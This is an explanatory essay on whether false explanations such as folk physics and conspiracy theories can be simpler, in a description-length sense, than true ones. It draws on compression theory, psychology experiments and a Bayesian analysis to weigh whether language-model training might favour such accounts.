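# When falsehood is simpler than truth: the evidence and the risks for language models

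## What it means for a false account to be simpler than a true one

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing, which contain many false explanations as well as true ones. Some of the false ones look simpler. "Heavier things fall faster" is shorter than an explanation involving gravity and air resistance, and a plot by one group explains more events with fewer causes than a series of accidents does. Information theory links good prediction to short description, so training might give such accounts an advantage over true ones. Whether it does depends largely on what "simpler" means.

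A false account is a false explanation, or a set of false claims, that competes with a true one about the same subject. The three kinds most likely to be simpler than the truth are folk science, conspiracy theories and manufactured doubt. Folk science is the intuitive theories about physics, biology and other subjects that people hold without being taught them. A conspiracy theory explains events by the secret action of a group. Some conspiracy theories are true, but only the false ones matter here. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, as tobacco companies did with the evidence on smoking and cancer. It doesn't have to offer an explanation of its own, so it is less obvious what about it could be simple.

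### The cost of a rule and the cost of its exceptions

The most exact notion of simplicity comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Any regularity in a set of data lets one write the data down in fewer symbols. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of 10,000 binary digits that repeat 0001 over and over. A one-line program prints the whole sequence, whereas for 10,000 tosses of a fair coin the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself. To compare hypotheses, the principle adds two lengths:

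L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already knows H, which only requires listing what H gets wrong. Their sum is the description length, and the best hypothesis is the one that makes it smallest.

Roos (2007), in *Three Concepts*, a lecture course at the University of Helsinki, works this out for a picture of 25 by 25 pixels, all black apart from some white dots. Listing every pixel takes 625 bits. Another way to describe the picture is to state the rule "everything is black", the number of exceptions, and which of the possible groups of that many pixels they form. That takes about 19 bits for one white dot, 80 for ten and 401 for a hundred. For 300 white dots it takes 629 bits, which is more than listing every pixel.

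Suppose a false rule takes 50 bits to state, plus 20 for each exception, while the true account takes 200 bits and has no exceptions. With seven exceptions, the false rule takes 190 bits and is shorter than the true account. With eight, it takes 210 and is longer. The rule is equally false in both cases, so which description is shorter depends on how many exceptions the data contain. A learner with a small sample may have seen only two or three. A learner with a large sample may also see few if the people who compiled it left exceptions out. If the world contains thirty exceptions and the records include only six, the false rule takes 170 bits for the records but 650 for the world. For example, someone who has only watched leaves, feathers and stones fall has seen hardly any exceptions to the rule that heavier things fall faster.

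These figures are invented, and the fixed 20 bits per exception is a simplification. In Roos's picture, the number of bits needed per exception drops from about eight with ten white dots to about four with a hundred, which would keep a false rule competitive as more exceptions accumulate.

The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language used to state it. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the difference never exceeds a constant, so it matters little when there are plenty of data. With few data, which is also when false rules do best, the choice of language can determine which hypothesis is selected.

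Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* shows that which of two explanations is simpler can depend on the language they are stated in. Norse villagers could explain lightning in a sentence, by an angry god, whereas Maxwell's equations take far longer to explain to a person. Yet a program that simulates the equations is much easier to write than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. It is not clear whether simplicity for a language model is closer to simplicity in human language or in computer code. A model learns from its text how people use words for anger, motive and revenge, which probably makes explanations in those terms simple for it, as they were for the villagers. But a large current model has also learned plenty of calculus, so Maxwell's equations may be simple for it too.

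### Why a model that predicts text also compresses it

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024. Researchers call the average penalty cross-entropy.

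These bits also measure storage. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the connection through arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s that turns any predictor into a file compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first symbol, each as wide as the model's probability for that symbol. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and repeats this until the text ends. In their example, which encodes "AIXI", the model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The I that follows narrows it to the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last symbol, the encoder writes a binary number that identifies the final interval. A well-predicted text leaves a wide interval, which takes only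 a few digits to identify. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the sum of the model's penalties, so lowering cross-entropy and compressing text are the same task. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, while the standard program gzip compressed it to 32.3%.

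But the 8.9% leaves out the model itself, whose seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues include them, the "compressed" Wikipedia is fourteen times as large as the original. The training penalty also leaves out the model's size. It corresponds to L(D|H), the length of the exceptions, and doesn't include L(H), the length of the rule. Training therefore doesn't directly favour a false rule for being 150 bits shorter to state than the truth. If training favours short rules, it must do so indirectly.

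The model's limited capacity is one such route. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat training as a two-part code with a limit on how much the model can store. The best use of that capacity is to store whatever saves the most bits overall, which means grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones. They found this order in experiments on artificial data. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and a model of a given size completely failed to learn facts that appeared in the training text below a certain frequency.

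Speed of learning may be another measure of simplicity. A sender can avoid transmitting a rule by sending the data in batches and encoding each batch with a model trained only on the earlier ones. The receiver repeats the training and gets the same model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study the regret, which is the number of extra bits this takes compared with using the finished model throughout. They prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network. The regret is small when a network learns a rule from a few examples. In the paper's image classification tests, the regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This gives some support to the idea that networks that generalise well have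 found short descriptions. But image labels are very different from rival explanations in text, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds for very large networks.

### Three senses of simplicity

The *Simplicity* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of simplicity: how few and concise a theory's principles are, and how few kinds of things it postulates. It notes that improving one typically worsens the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it, which added an object to the world but let them keep the laws of celestial mechanics short.

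Three senses of "simple" matter for accounts that compete in text. An account is simple in wording if it is short, repetitive or easy to read. It is simple in causes if it explains many events with few causes or agents. It is simple to predict if it follows a rule that lets a learner work out the next claim.

An explanation can be short and name a single cause without making the facts any shorter to describe. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and the novelist Robert Heinlein jokingly offered one that would fit any facts: the lady down the street is a witch, and she did it. *Occam's Razor* applies this explanation to the sequence 0101010101. To tell a friend what happened, one has to say that the lady is a witch and that she made the sequence come out 0101010101. The message must still include every digit, so adding the witch makes it longer. A rule such as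 "alternate 0 and 1" names no cause but does shorten the message, and it saves more as the sequence gets longer.

One reader of the essay objected that a witch would be likelier to produce a neat sequence than a messy one, so the accusation carries some information. The reply was that this information comes from the neat pattern, which one could send without mentioning the witch. I think the reply is right about sequences of digits.

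The reply is correct, and it shows that adding a hidden agent to an account is justified only if the account describes the agent's aims in enough detail to predict what happens next.

### Compressing what people write

Blaming a witch works much better as a way to compress what villagers write about their misfortunes than as a way to compress the misfortunes themselves. Suppose they blame her for everything. Their theory cannot predict whether the milk will sour tomorrow, so it saves no bits in describing the milk. But a model given their letters will quickly learn that every report of soured milk or a dead cow ends by blaming the witch, and this saves bits in every line. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality".

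How often people repeat a claim therefore matters as well as its structure. Suppose nine letters in ten blame the witch for the sour milk and one blames the warm weather. A model that gives the witch a probability of 0.9 and the weather 0.1 has an average loss of 0.47 bits at that point in the letter. A model with the probabilities reversed is mostly right about milk, but its average loss is 3 bits. Training pushes towards the first model. Repetition also makes a model more likely to use some of its limited capacity to store a claim, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. A model that has learned the villagers' rule can also complete a sentence about a misfortune it has never read about, which repetition alone would not make possible.

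However, a word's frequency appears to be a poor predictor of whether a model will say it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories, with favourites such as Sahara, quartz and Zeus. The favourite was the answer with the highest overall word frequency in only 14 categories. More frequent words did tend to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The models may still be imitating people, because a word's overall frequency is only a rough measure of how often people give it in reply to a particular question.

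False accounts also differ from the errors people usually mean when they say a model hallucinates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model has to memorise each one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Such errors are random, whereas the villagers' errors are coherent, meaning that they all follow one rule, which a model can learn.

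### What the risk depends on

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the equivalence with compression applies to this stage. Kalai and colleagues note that the text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, which the model may reproduce. In post-training, developers shape how the model replies to users by training it further on example answers and on ratings from people or automatic checks. Matching the text is then no longer the only aim, and a low rating for a false answer can make the model less likely to give that answer, however often people write it.

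For simple false accounts to pose a risk of their own, four claims have to hold together:

1. The false account is simpler than the true one in a stated sense. A slogan can be short in wording and still leave every event unexplained.
2. Training favours that same kind of simplicity, beyond its general pull towards whatever people repeat. Krestnikov's experiments, with models that learn from right and wrong answers to the same problems, bear on this claim.
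3. Released models show the effect. A tendency in a small experimental model may disappear in a larger one, or after post-training.
4. Ordinary correction misses it, whether developers attempt it by filtering the training text or by rating the answers.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if people like explanations with few causes, that helps explain why false accounts are common in writing, but it does not show that training itself biases a model toward them.

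There is some evidence against the fourth claim. Kalai and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. Falsehoods that raters readily recognise are therefore less likely to do lasting harm than errors the raters share, which may include much of folk science. Manufactured doubt is also more likely to do lasting harm, because raters can easily mistake it for proper scientific caution.

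## Experiments on intuitive science and the preference for simple explanations

Psychologists have studied folk science in the laboratory for more than forty years, mostly by asking people to predict how objects move, explain how everyday devices work, or judge scientific statements quickly. They have also used invented diseases to test whether people prefer an explanation with fewer causes when the evidence favours one with more. These experiments show which intuitive rules people follow and how much they value having few causes, but they don't test whether an intuitive rule is shorter than the true one, which depends on what the rule has to cover.

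### The ball and the curved tube

In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths, and asked them to draw where each ball would go once nothing forced it to curve. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics, 22 had taken one high school course, and ten had taken at least one college course. The correct answer was always a straight line. *Naive physics*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that December, reported that 33% of the students thought a ball leaving a C-shaped tube would keep curving, and 51% thought so for a spiral tube. For a ball whirled on a string and then released, 30% thought it would keep curving.

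The wrong answers followed a coherent pattern, and some students explained their reasoning in interviews. They thought that the tube or the string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off. Medieval scholars had a similar theory, in which a moving body keeps going until its "impetus" runs out.

The error shrinks when the task is more lifelike. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the correct path from a tube when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out. *Tangled Physics* (2024) describes people making striking mistakes when they trace with a pen the path of a weight cut from a swinging pendulum, and far fewer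 when they move a cup to catch an animated one. The pen-and-paper results are probably more relevant to written text, because people write about motion from what they can put into words, which seems to be less accurate than their catching.

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse. If people expected a curved path before they learned anything, the youngest children should have done worst. Perhaps children learn from experience to expect a curved path at around school age, and some later learn to overrule that expectation.

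In a review, Hubbard (2022) notes that some researchers treat belief in impetus as an implicit theory of physics, while others treat it as a heuristic, a rough shortcut for making judgments. The 1980 results fit the heuristic account at least as well as the theory account. Someone with a firm theory of curving momentum should apply it to every curved tube, yet many more students drew a curved path for the spiral tube than for the C-shaped one.

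### Impetus against Newton

The part of impetus theory that fits everyday life is the idea that motion fades. Suppose someone pushes a book across a table at 3 metres per second, and it slides 1.5 metres and stops after one second. On the impetus account, the push gave the book a supply of motion, and books on this table lose 3 metres per second of it every second. Newton's account needs more assumptions: a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, force equals mass times acceleration, and friction is proportional to the book's weight. The mass cancels out, leaving a deceleration of 3 metres per second every second.

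Both accounts predict the same stopping distance, and both need one measured number for each kind of surface. The extra ideas in Newton's account, such as force and mass, don't improve the predictions for sliding books and pushed carts, so the impetus rule is the shorter description of these cases. More observations of the same kind would not change this, because both accounts predict them correctly.

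The impetus rule needs additions or changes to cover other kinds of motion. If a ball is thrown horizontally at 10 metres per second from a height of 1.25 metres, Newton's laws, with gravity as the only force, predict that it will land about 5 metres away after about half a second. Its forward speed stays the same while its downward speed grows, and the fall takes the same time however fast the ball is thrown. The impetus rule can't predict the landing point until someone adds a rule for how impetus combines with weight. For a puck on an air table, impetus would have to fade at a rate close to zero, and for a spacecraft coasting between planets it would not fade at all, which removes the central idea of the theory.

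The Moon's motion is even harder for impetus theory to explain, because it neither fades nor follows a straight line. In Newton's theory, the Moon falls towards the Earth just as an apple does. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 1/3,600 of the apple's rate. In one second this moves it about 1.4 millimetres away from a straight line, which is just enough to keep it in orbit.

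Like any short false rule, impetus theory stops being simpler than the truth once it needs enough exceptions. Each exception covers a whole kind of motion rather than a single observation, so the variety of the data matters more than the amount. An observer could watch ten thousand books slide across a table and have no reason to abandon impetus theory, but would have one after also seeing how a thrown ball, an air-table puck, a spacecraft and the Moon move.

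The belief that the ball keeps curving has no such advantage. Balls leave curved tubes in a straight line, on ordinary floors as well as in space, so a rule that preserves the curve gets common cases wrong. The rule also needs an extra number for how quickly the path straightens out. The best-known error in intuitive physics is therefore a poor example of a falsehood that is simpler than the truth. It may come from a vaguer rule, that things carry on as they were going, which is very short but doesn't specify whether the ball continues straight or along the curve.

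Similarly, in biology, many people think of a species as having an essence, an inner nature that all its members share and that makes them what they are. This belief works very well on a farm over one lifetime, where it predicts that calves will grow into cows and that most of what a farmer learns from one cow will apply to the next. But it explains poorly why there are fossils of intermediate forms or why bacteria become resistant to a drug. Natural selection covers all of these cases with three statements: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

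Explanations by purpose are also short. "Giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high leaves" takes fewer words than an account of many generations of giraffes, and it correctly describes a use of the neck. But if evolution aimed at useful results, we would need separate explanations for why blind cave fish have remnants of eyes and why cold people get goose bumps. The intuitive account probably has a smaller advantage here than impetus has in mechanics, because the principle of natural selection is itself short, even though applying it to a particular trait takes many words.

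In both subjects, the folk account is simpler only for a narrow range of data, roughly what one person encounters without instruments or books.

### How students judge statements that conflict with intuition

Many people learn the scientific account at school, but the intuitive one seems to survive alongside it. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 short statements about ten subjects as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Intuition and science give the same answer for half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". They give opposite answers for the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth" and "1/13 is greater than 1/30", which is true although 13 is smaller than 30.

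The students did worse on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. They were also slower in all ten, though in inheritance and mechanics the difference in time was small enough to be chance. Five of the subjects show the range:

| Subject | Correct when intuition agrees with science | Correct when they conflict | Extra time for conflicting statements (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 |
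| Matter | 90% | 61% | 404 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 |

On statements about mechanics and evolution where intuition and science conflict, the students did no better than if they had guessed between the two possible answers, which would give 50%. They weren't simply following intuition, because then they would have got nearly all of these statements wrong.

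Simpler wording cannot explain these results. "The Earth revolves around the sun" contains the same words as its false counterpart, and Shtulman and Valcarcel kept the average number of words about equal across the two kinds of statement. But they did not match the statements for familiarity. Most people have had more reason to think about fish being alive than about coral being alive, which may account for some of the delay.

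Other evidence suggests that the old intuitions persist. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite a study in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. They also cite work showing that young children and adults with Alzheimer's disease accept explanations by purpose, such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink". Healthy adults the same age as the patients reject these explanations, but undergraduates accept more of them under time pressure. In a later experiment with the same kinds of statement, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) compared 104 adults with an average age of about 20 and 48 with an average age of 65, and found that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science.

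### How little of the theory people can state

People usually can't write out their folk theories in full, which makes those theories hard to compare with scientific ones. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again and gave lower scores. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures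 such as cooking pasta.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about unrelated things as well. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, they gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation, that trying to explain a zip makes people notice particular gaps in what they know about zips. The attempt may instead make them more modest in general, without showing them what they don't know. On either interpretation, they had less of a theory at the start than they thought.

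Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concludes that lay explanations are remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. This weakens the case that folk science is an efficient compression of experience. An explanation that leaves out how a zip works is short, but it doesn't help predict what a jammed zip will do. When people give inconsistent answers, no single rule can predict those answers. The impetus theory is unusual among folk theories because it is definite enough for its length to be measured.

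### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested directly whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Students read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases always cause one each, so the alien has either the first disease or both of the others. Each explanation accounts for both symptoms. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

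In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the version that most favoured two diseases, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, so having both is ten times as likely as having the single disease. Still, 39% of the students chose the single disease. When two diseases were only twice as likely as one, 67% chose the single disease. Most of the students could multiply probabilities correctly in a separate maths problem, but those who could were hardly more likely to choose the two diseases when the odds favoured them.

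Lombrozo estimated that the students behaved as if they started with odds of about four to one in favour of a single cause, before considering the frequencies. If the frequencies favour two diseases by two to one, these starting odds shift the balance to two to one for the single disease, and two thirds of the students should choose it, as they did. A factor of four is only 2 bits, so fairly modest evidence should outweigh the preference. Her estimate is much lower than the figure given by Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, where they describe her participants as changing their minds only when the complex explanation was at least ten times as probable.

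In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease, instead of reading totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where two diseases were twice as likely as one, the single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. Students who had chosen the two diseases estimated 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. Lombrozo argues that the choice probably distorted the estimates, because no such gap appeared where the frequencies made the single disease a reasonable choice. This result is more worrying for anyone who learns from people's reports, because these students' reports would already favour the simpler account.

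The preference also becomes much weaker when people are told how common each explanation is. In the last experiment, with 48 students, some were told that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had the single one. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who had to work out the number with both. Asking other students for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, with 46% still choosing one disease. People seem to use simplicity mainly as a substitute for probabilities they haven't been given.

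### When people want more causes

The alien diseases favour simple explanations more than most cases do, because both explanations fit the symptoms perfectly. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) changed this by saying only that a disease "can" cause a symptom. People rated which kind of patient was more common on a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two diseases), and their average was −2.19. When asked which patient was more likely to develop both symptoms, they averaged +1.41. They thus treated the simpler explanation as more probable before considering the evidence, but the more complex one as a better fit to it. When people then chose between explanations, their preference for one cause fell from 3.81 points when diseases always caused their symptoms to between 2.5 and 3 when they often did. The preference was also stronger for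 physical systems than for social ones.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes connect to the effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when people chose between one and two causes for two separate effects, as with the aliens. It was modest when they chose between one and two causes for a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. In this study, an explanation is simpler when it leaves fewer causes unexplained, so a long chain of events counts as simple if it all goes back to one source.

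For realistic events, people often want more complex explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people look for an explanation about as complex as the event, which they call complexity matching. In their first study, 286 people read short stories, such as one about a university having a great year, that included either one piece of good news or three. On a nine-point scale, they expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 for one piece of news and 5.59 for three. In another study, 253 people read stories of equal length and expected a more complex explanation when the news was mixed than when it was all good or all bad. The differences are reliable but small, at around half a point.

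Another 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. The raters were more satisfied with complex explanations even for the simple stories, though the effect was about twice as strong for the complex stories. Lim and Oppenheimer also discuss a 2017 study in which Zemla and colleagues asked real questions, such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. People preferred an answer that gave several reasons to one that gave only some of those reasons.

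People in these studies prefer the explanation with the fewest causes only some of the time. The preference is clearest when the explanations are bare statements that fit the facts equally well, and when nobody tells people the relevant odds.

### From the laboratory to written text

Most of these tasks involve choosing an answer, drawing a line or pressing a key, but Lim and Oppenheimer asked 201 people to write a compelling explanation for one of the stories. People wrote about 31 words on average for complex stories and 26 for simple ones, while the number of causes barely changed (1.29 and 1.26). Writers made an explanation more complex by elaborating on a cause they had already given. If people generally write this way, text will contain many explanations that use many words to describe few causes, and readers may like them better for their length. However, the participants were paid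 volunteers writing a few sentences about invented companies and baseball teams, so the result may not hold for other writing.

A collection of text also weights people very differently from a laboratory sample. Each student in Shtulman and Valcarcel's experiment counted once and took about four seconds per statement. Physics textbooks are written by people who know the subject and have time to revise, and are sometimes copied and paraphrased thousands of times. Many sentences that mention a curving ball or a purposeful giraffe do so to correct the mistake. None of these experiments measures how often people write the intuitive account as fact, which matters more for a language model than the proportion of students who believe it.

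Text also covers a much wider range of data than one person's experience, including orbits, ballistics tables and the fossil record alongside stories about pushing furniture. Over that range, the scientific accounts are shorter, which should favour them in a model that treats all of the data as one subject. But a model may not do this, because keeping a separate rule that works well for stories about furniture adds little complexity, even if the model has also learned Newton's laws. The students who had learned mechanics and still hesitated over it seem to have kept both accounts in a similar way. Only tests of released models can show whether they do the same.

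## Whether conspiracy theories are simpler than the accounts they reject

A conspiracy theory can explain far more than the belief that heavier things fall faster, which covers little besides how things fall. Believers may blame the same secret group for a pandemic and a bank failure, which replaces two causes with one. But the group also needs members, methods and a way to keep everyone quiet, and each of these makes the account longer. The theory is simpler than the account it rejects only if sharing one cause shortens the explanation by more than these details lengthen it.

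### Simple answers and elaborate plots

Surveys provide some evidence that simplicity attracts people to these theories. *Why Education Predicts Decreased Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (van Prooijen, 2017) examined why more educated people are less likely to believe in them. The first survey had more than 4,000 respondents, all readers of a Dutch popular science journal, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. A belief that complex problems have simple solutions accounted for part of the link with education, as did feelings of powerlessness and people's sense of their own social class. A second, nationally representative survey confirmed the results for simple solutions and powerlessness, but not for class. These are traits of the respondents, though, and someone who thinks that most problems have simple solutions could still accept a very complicated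 story about who is blocking those solutions.

Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, describe conspiracy theories as complex, because they involve many people coordinating their actions; speculative, because the actions are secret; and hard to refute, because anyone who offers contrary evidence may be part of the plot. These are all weaknesses by the usual standards of science, but Douglas and colleagues think people accept them in return for a broad explanation that protects their existing beliefs from contradiction. They also report that belief is stronger when an event is so large that a mundane explanation seems unsatisfying. This fits Lim and Oppenheimer's finding that people want explanations to be roughly as complex as the event.

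Conspiracy theories about the attacks of September 11, 2001 are far more complex than the official account, which is odd if such theories are supposed to provide simple answers. Raab, Ortlieb and colleagues (2013) raise this puzzle in *Thirty shades of truth* and describe an experiment in which 30 people built their own accounts of the attacks. Each person received a deck of 29 or 42 cards. Some cards had statements from official reports, while others alleged, for example, that the US government had let the attacks happen. The larger deck also included claims that the government had carried them out. People used about 15 cards on average, and most produced a story that could count as a conspiracy theory.

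No two stories were alike, but this is weak evidence of variety because there are more than 77 million ways to choose 15 cards from 29. The mixing of official and conspiratorial statements is more informative, and a questionnaire item such as "9/11 was an inside job" would have missed it. A story with 15 parts is also not a simple answer.

Readers also tend to see conspiracy theories as more complex. Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg (2022), in *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, asked 192 people to rate the complexity of explanations of ten events or mysteries, including the death of Princess Diana and the Moon landings, from 0 to 100. The conspiracy versions averaged 45.7 and the factual ones 41.1. Published conspiracy theories may have more parts, so a second experiment used new ones with the same number of parts and the same causal structure as the factual versions. One pair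 concerned *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon from 1962. In both versions a government paid Hollywood producers to air it, but in one the government was Soviet and wanted to spread propaganda. Participants still rated the conspiracy versions as more complex, at 40.5 compared with 33.3. Marsh and colleagues suggest that secrecy leads people to imagine steps that the explanation doesn't mention.

In both experiments, people who rated the conspiracy theories as more complex also found them more believable, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.35. For factual explanations, the correlations were slightly negative and could have been due to chance. However, the new conspiracy theories averaged 14.7 out of 100 for believability, so people who found them more believable were mostly rejecting them less firmly.

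In *Go Big or Go Hoax* (Marsh and Kleinberg, 2025), 400 Americans rated conspiracy theories as explaining less of what happened than factual explanations did. The study used 40 little-known theories, each paired with a factual explanation within five words of the same length. On average, people scored the conspiracy theories 32.3 out of 100 for how much of what happened they covered, and the factual explanations 45.3. They also thought that new discoveries would fit the conspiracy theories less well (35.1 versus 55.5).

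Marsh and Kleinberg point out that a conspiracy theory often fits one outcome very closely. A theory that someone manufactured the Zika virus to harm a particular population doesn't explain other viruses, whereas a scientific account of transmission applies to all of them. Still, the conspiracy theories that people thought explained more were also the ones they believed more, with a correlation of 0.79. Either judgment could influence the other, since people who dismiss a theory may rate it lower on every scale. The ratings also concerned one event at a time, so they could not capture any simplicity gained by blaming one group for many events.

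### What a hidden connection adds

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, offer a way to separate these qualities. They start from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an explanation, given some facts, is proportional to its probability before the facts multiplied by the probability it gives to the facts. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the sum then splits into four parts:

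log p(E|x) = Σ log p(xᵢ|E) + log [ p(x|E) / Π p(xᵢ|E) ] + Σ log Tᵢ(E) + log π(E) + constant

E is the explanation, and x stands for all the facts, x₁ to xₙ. The first part, descriptiveness, adds up how well E predicts each fact on its own. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better E predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. For example, economists once proposed a general law that inflation falls as unemployment rises, so knowing one would help predict the other. An explanation that includes this law gets credit for the pattern as well as for each figure.

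The third part covers qualities, such as simplicity, that people can judge before seeing any facts. The fourth covers background considerations, such as how much to trust the institutions involved. The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

With base-2 logarithms, this is the negative of the description length, provided that longer explanations start with correspondingly lower probabilities. The first two parts correspond to L(D|H), the bits needed to describe the facts given the explanation, and the third and fourth to L(H), the bits needed to describe the explanation itself.

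The everyday idea of simplicity combines parsimony and unification, which this account separates. Parsimony means having few hidden causes or principles. Unification is the co-explanation one would expect if the explanation were true, and it is high when a theory describes a world of patterns instead of coincidences. A theory that connects everything through many hidden links can have high unification but very little parsimony. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that this kind of theory resembles a conspiracy theory. If they are right, a conspiracy theory can satisfy a taste for simple answers even though it requires many plotters.

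Bayes' rule gives co-explanation and simplicity equal weight. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, a conspiracy theorist may give co-explanation more weight, which makes a false theory look better than it should.

### A blackout with four coincidences

Suppose a city loses power on the night before an election. An inquiry finds that an alarm failed to sound, a security camera was off, the engineer on duty had gone home, and the log for that night is missing. Suppose also that each happens on one night in eight, for ordinary reasons and independently of the others. The probability of all four on the same night is then 1 in 4,096, which corresponds to 12 bits.

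The rival explanation is a plot, which we can simplify by assuming that the saboteurs strike on one night in eight, always do all four things, and are the only cause of any of them. Each fact alone still has a probability of one in eight, so the two explanations are equally descriptive. But under the plot the four things always happen together, so the probability of the whole set is also one in eight. That is 3 bits instead of 12, so the plot gains 9 bits from co-explanation.

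To get those 9 bits, the plot needs at least seven auxiliary claims:

1. A group wanted to disrupt the election.
2. Someone in the group could silence the alarm.
3. Someone could switch off the camera.
4. Someone persuaded the engineer to leave.
5. Someone removed the log.
6. Nobody involved has talked since.
7. The inquiry either missed the plot or helped to hide it.

If each claim has a probability of one in four given the ones before it, each adds 2 bits and together they add 14. The ordinary explanation needs no extra claims, because the rate of one night in eight already allows for worn-out parts and careless staff.

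| | Four separate failures | One plot |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −12 | −12 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | +9 |
| Cost of auxiliary claims | 0 | −14 |
| Total (bits) | −12 | −17 |

The ordinary explanation scores 5 bits higher than the plot, so it is 32 times as probable. Someone who has all the facts right but counts co-explanation twice would give the plot −8 bits instead of −17, and would think it 16 times as probable as the ordinary explanation.

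A believer could also reach nearly the same view by leaving out claims 6 and 7. Without them the plot is only 1 bit behind, and people telling the story for the first time have little reason to mention them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that a conspiracy theory looks quite simple but grows more complex as its supporters have to explain contrary evidence and the cover-up. If the inquiry found a week-old repair request for the alarm, believers would need an eighth claim, that somebody forged it.

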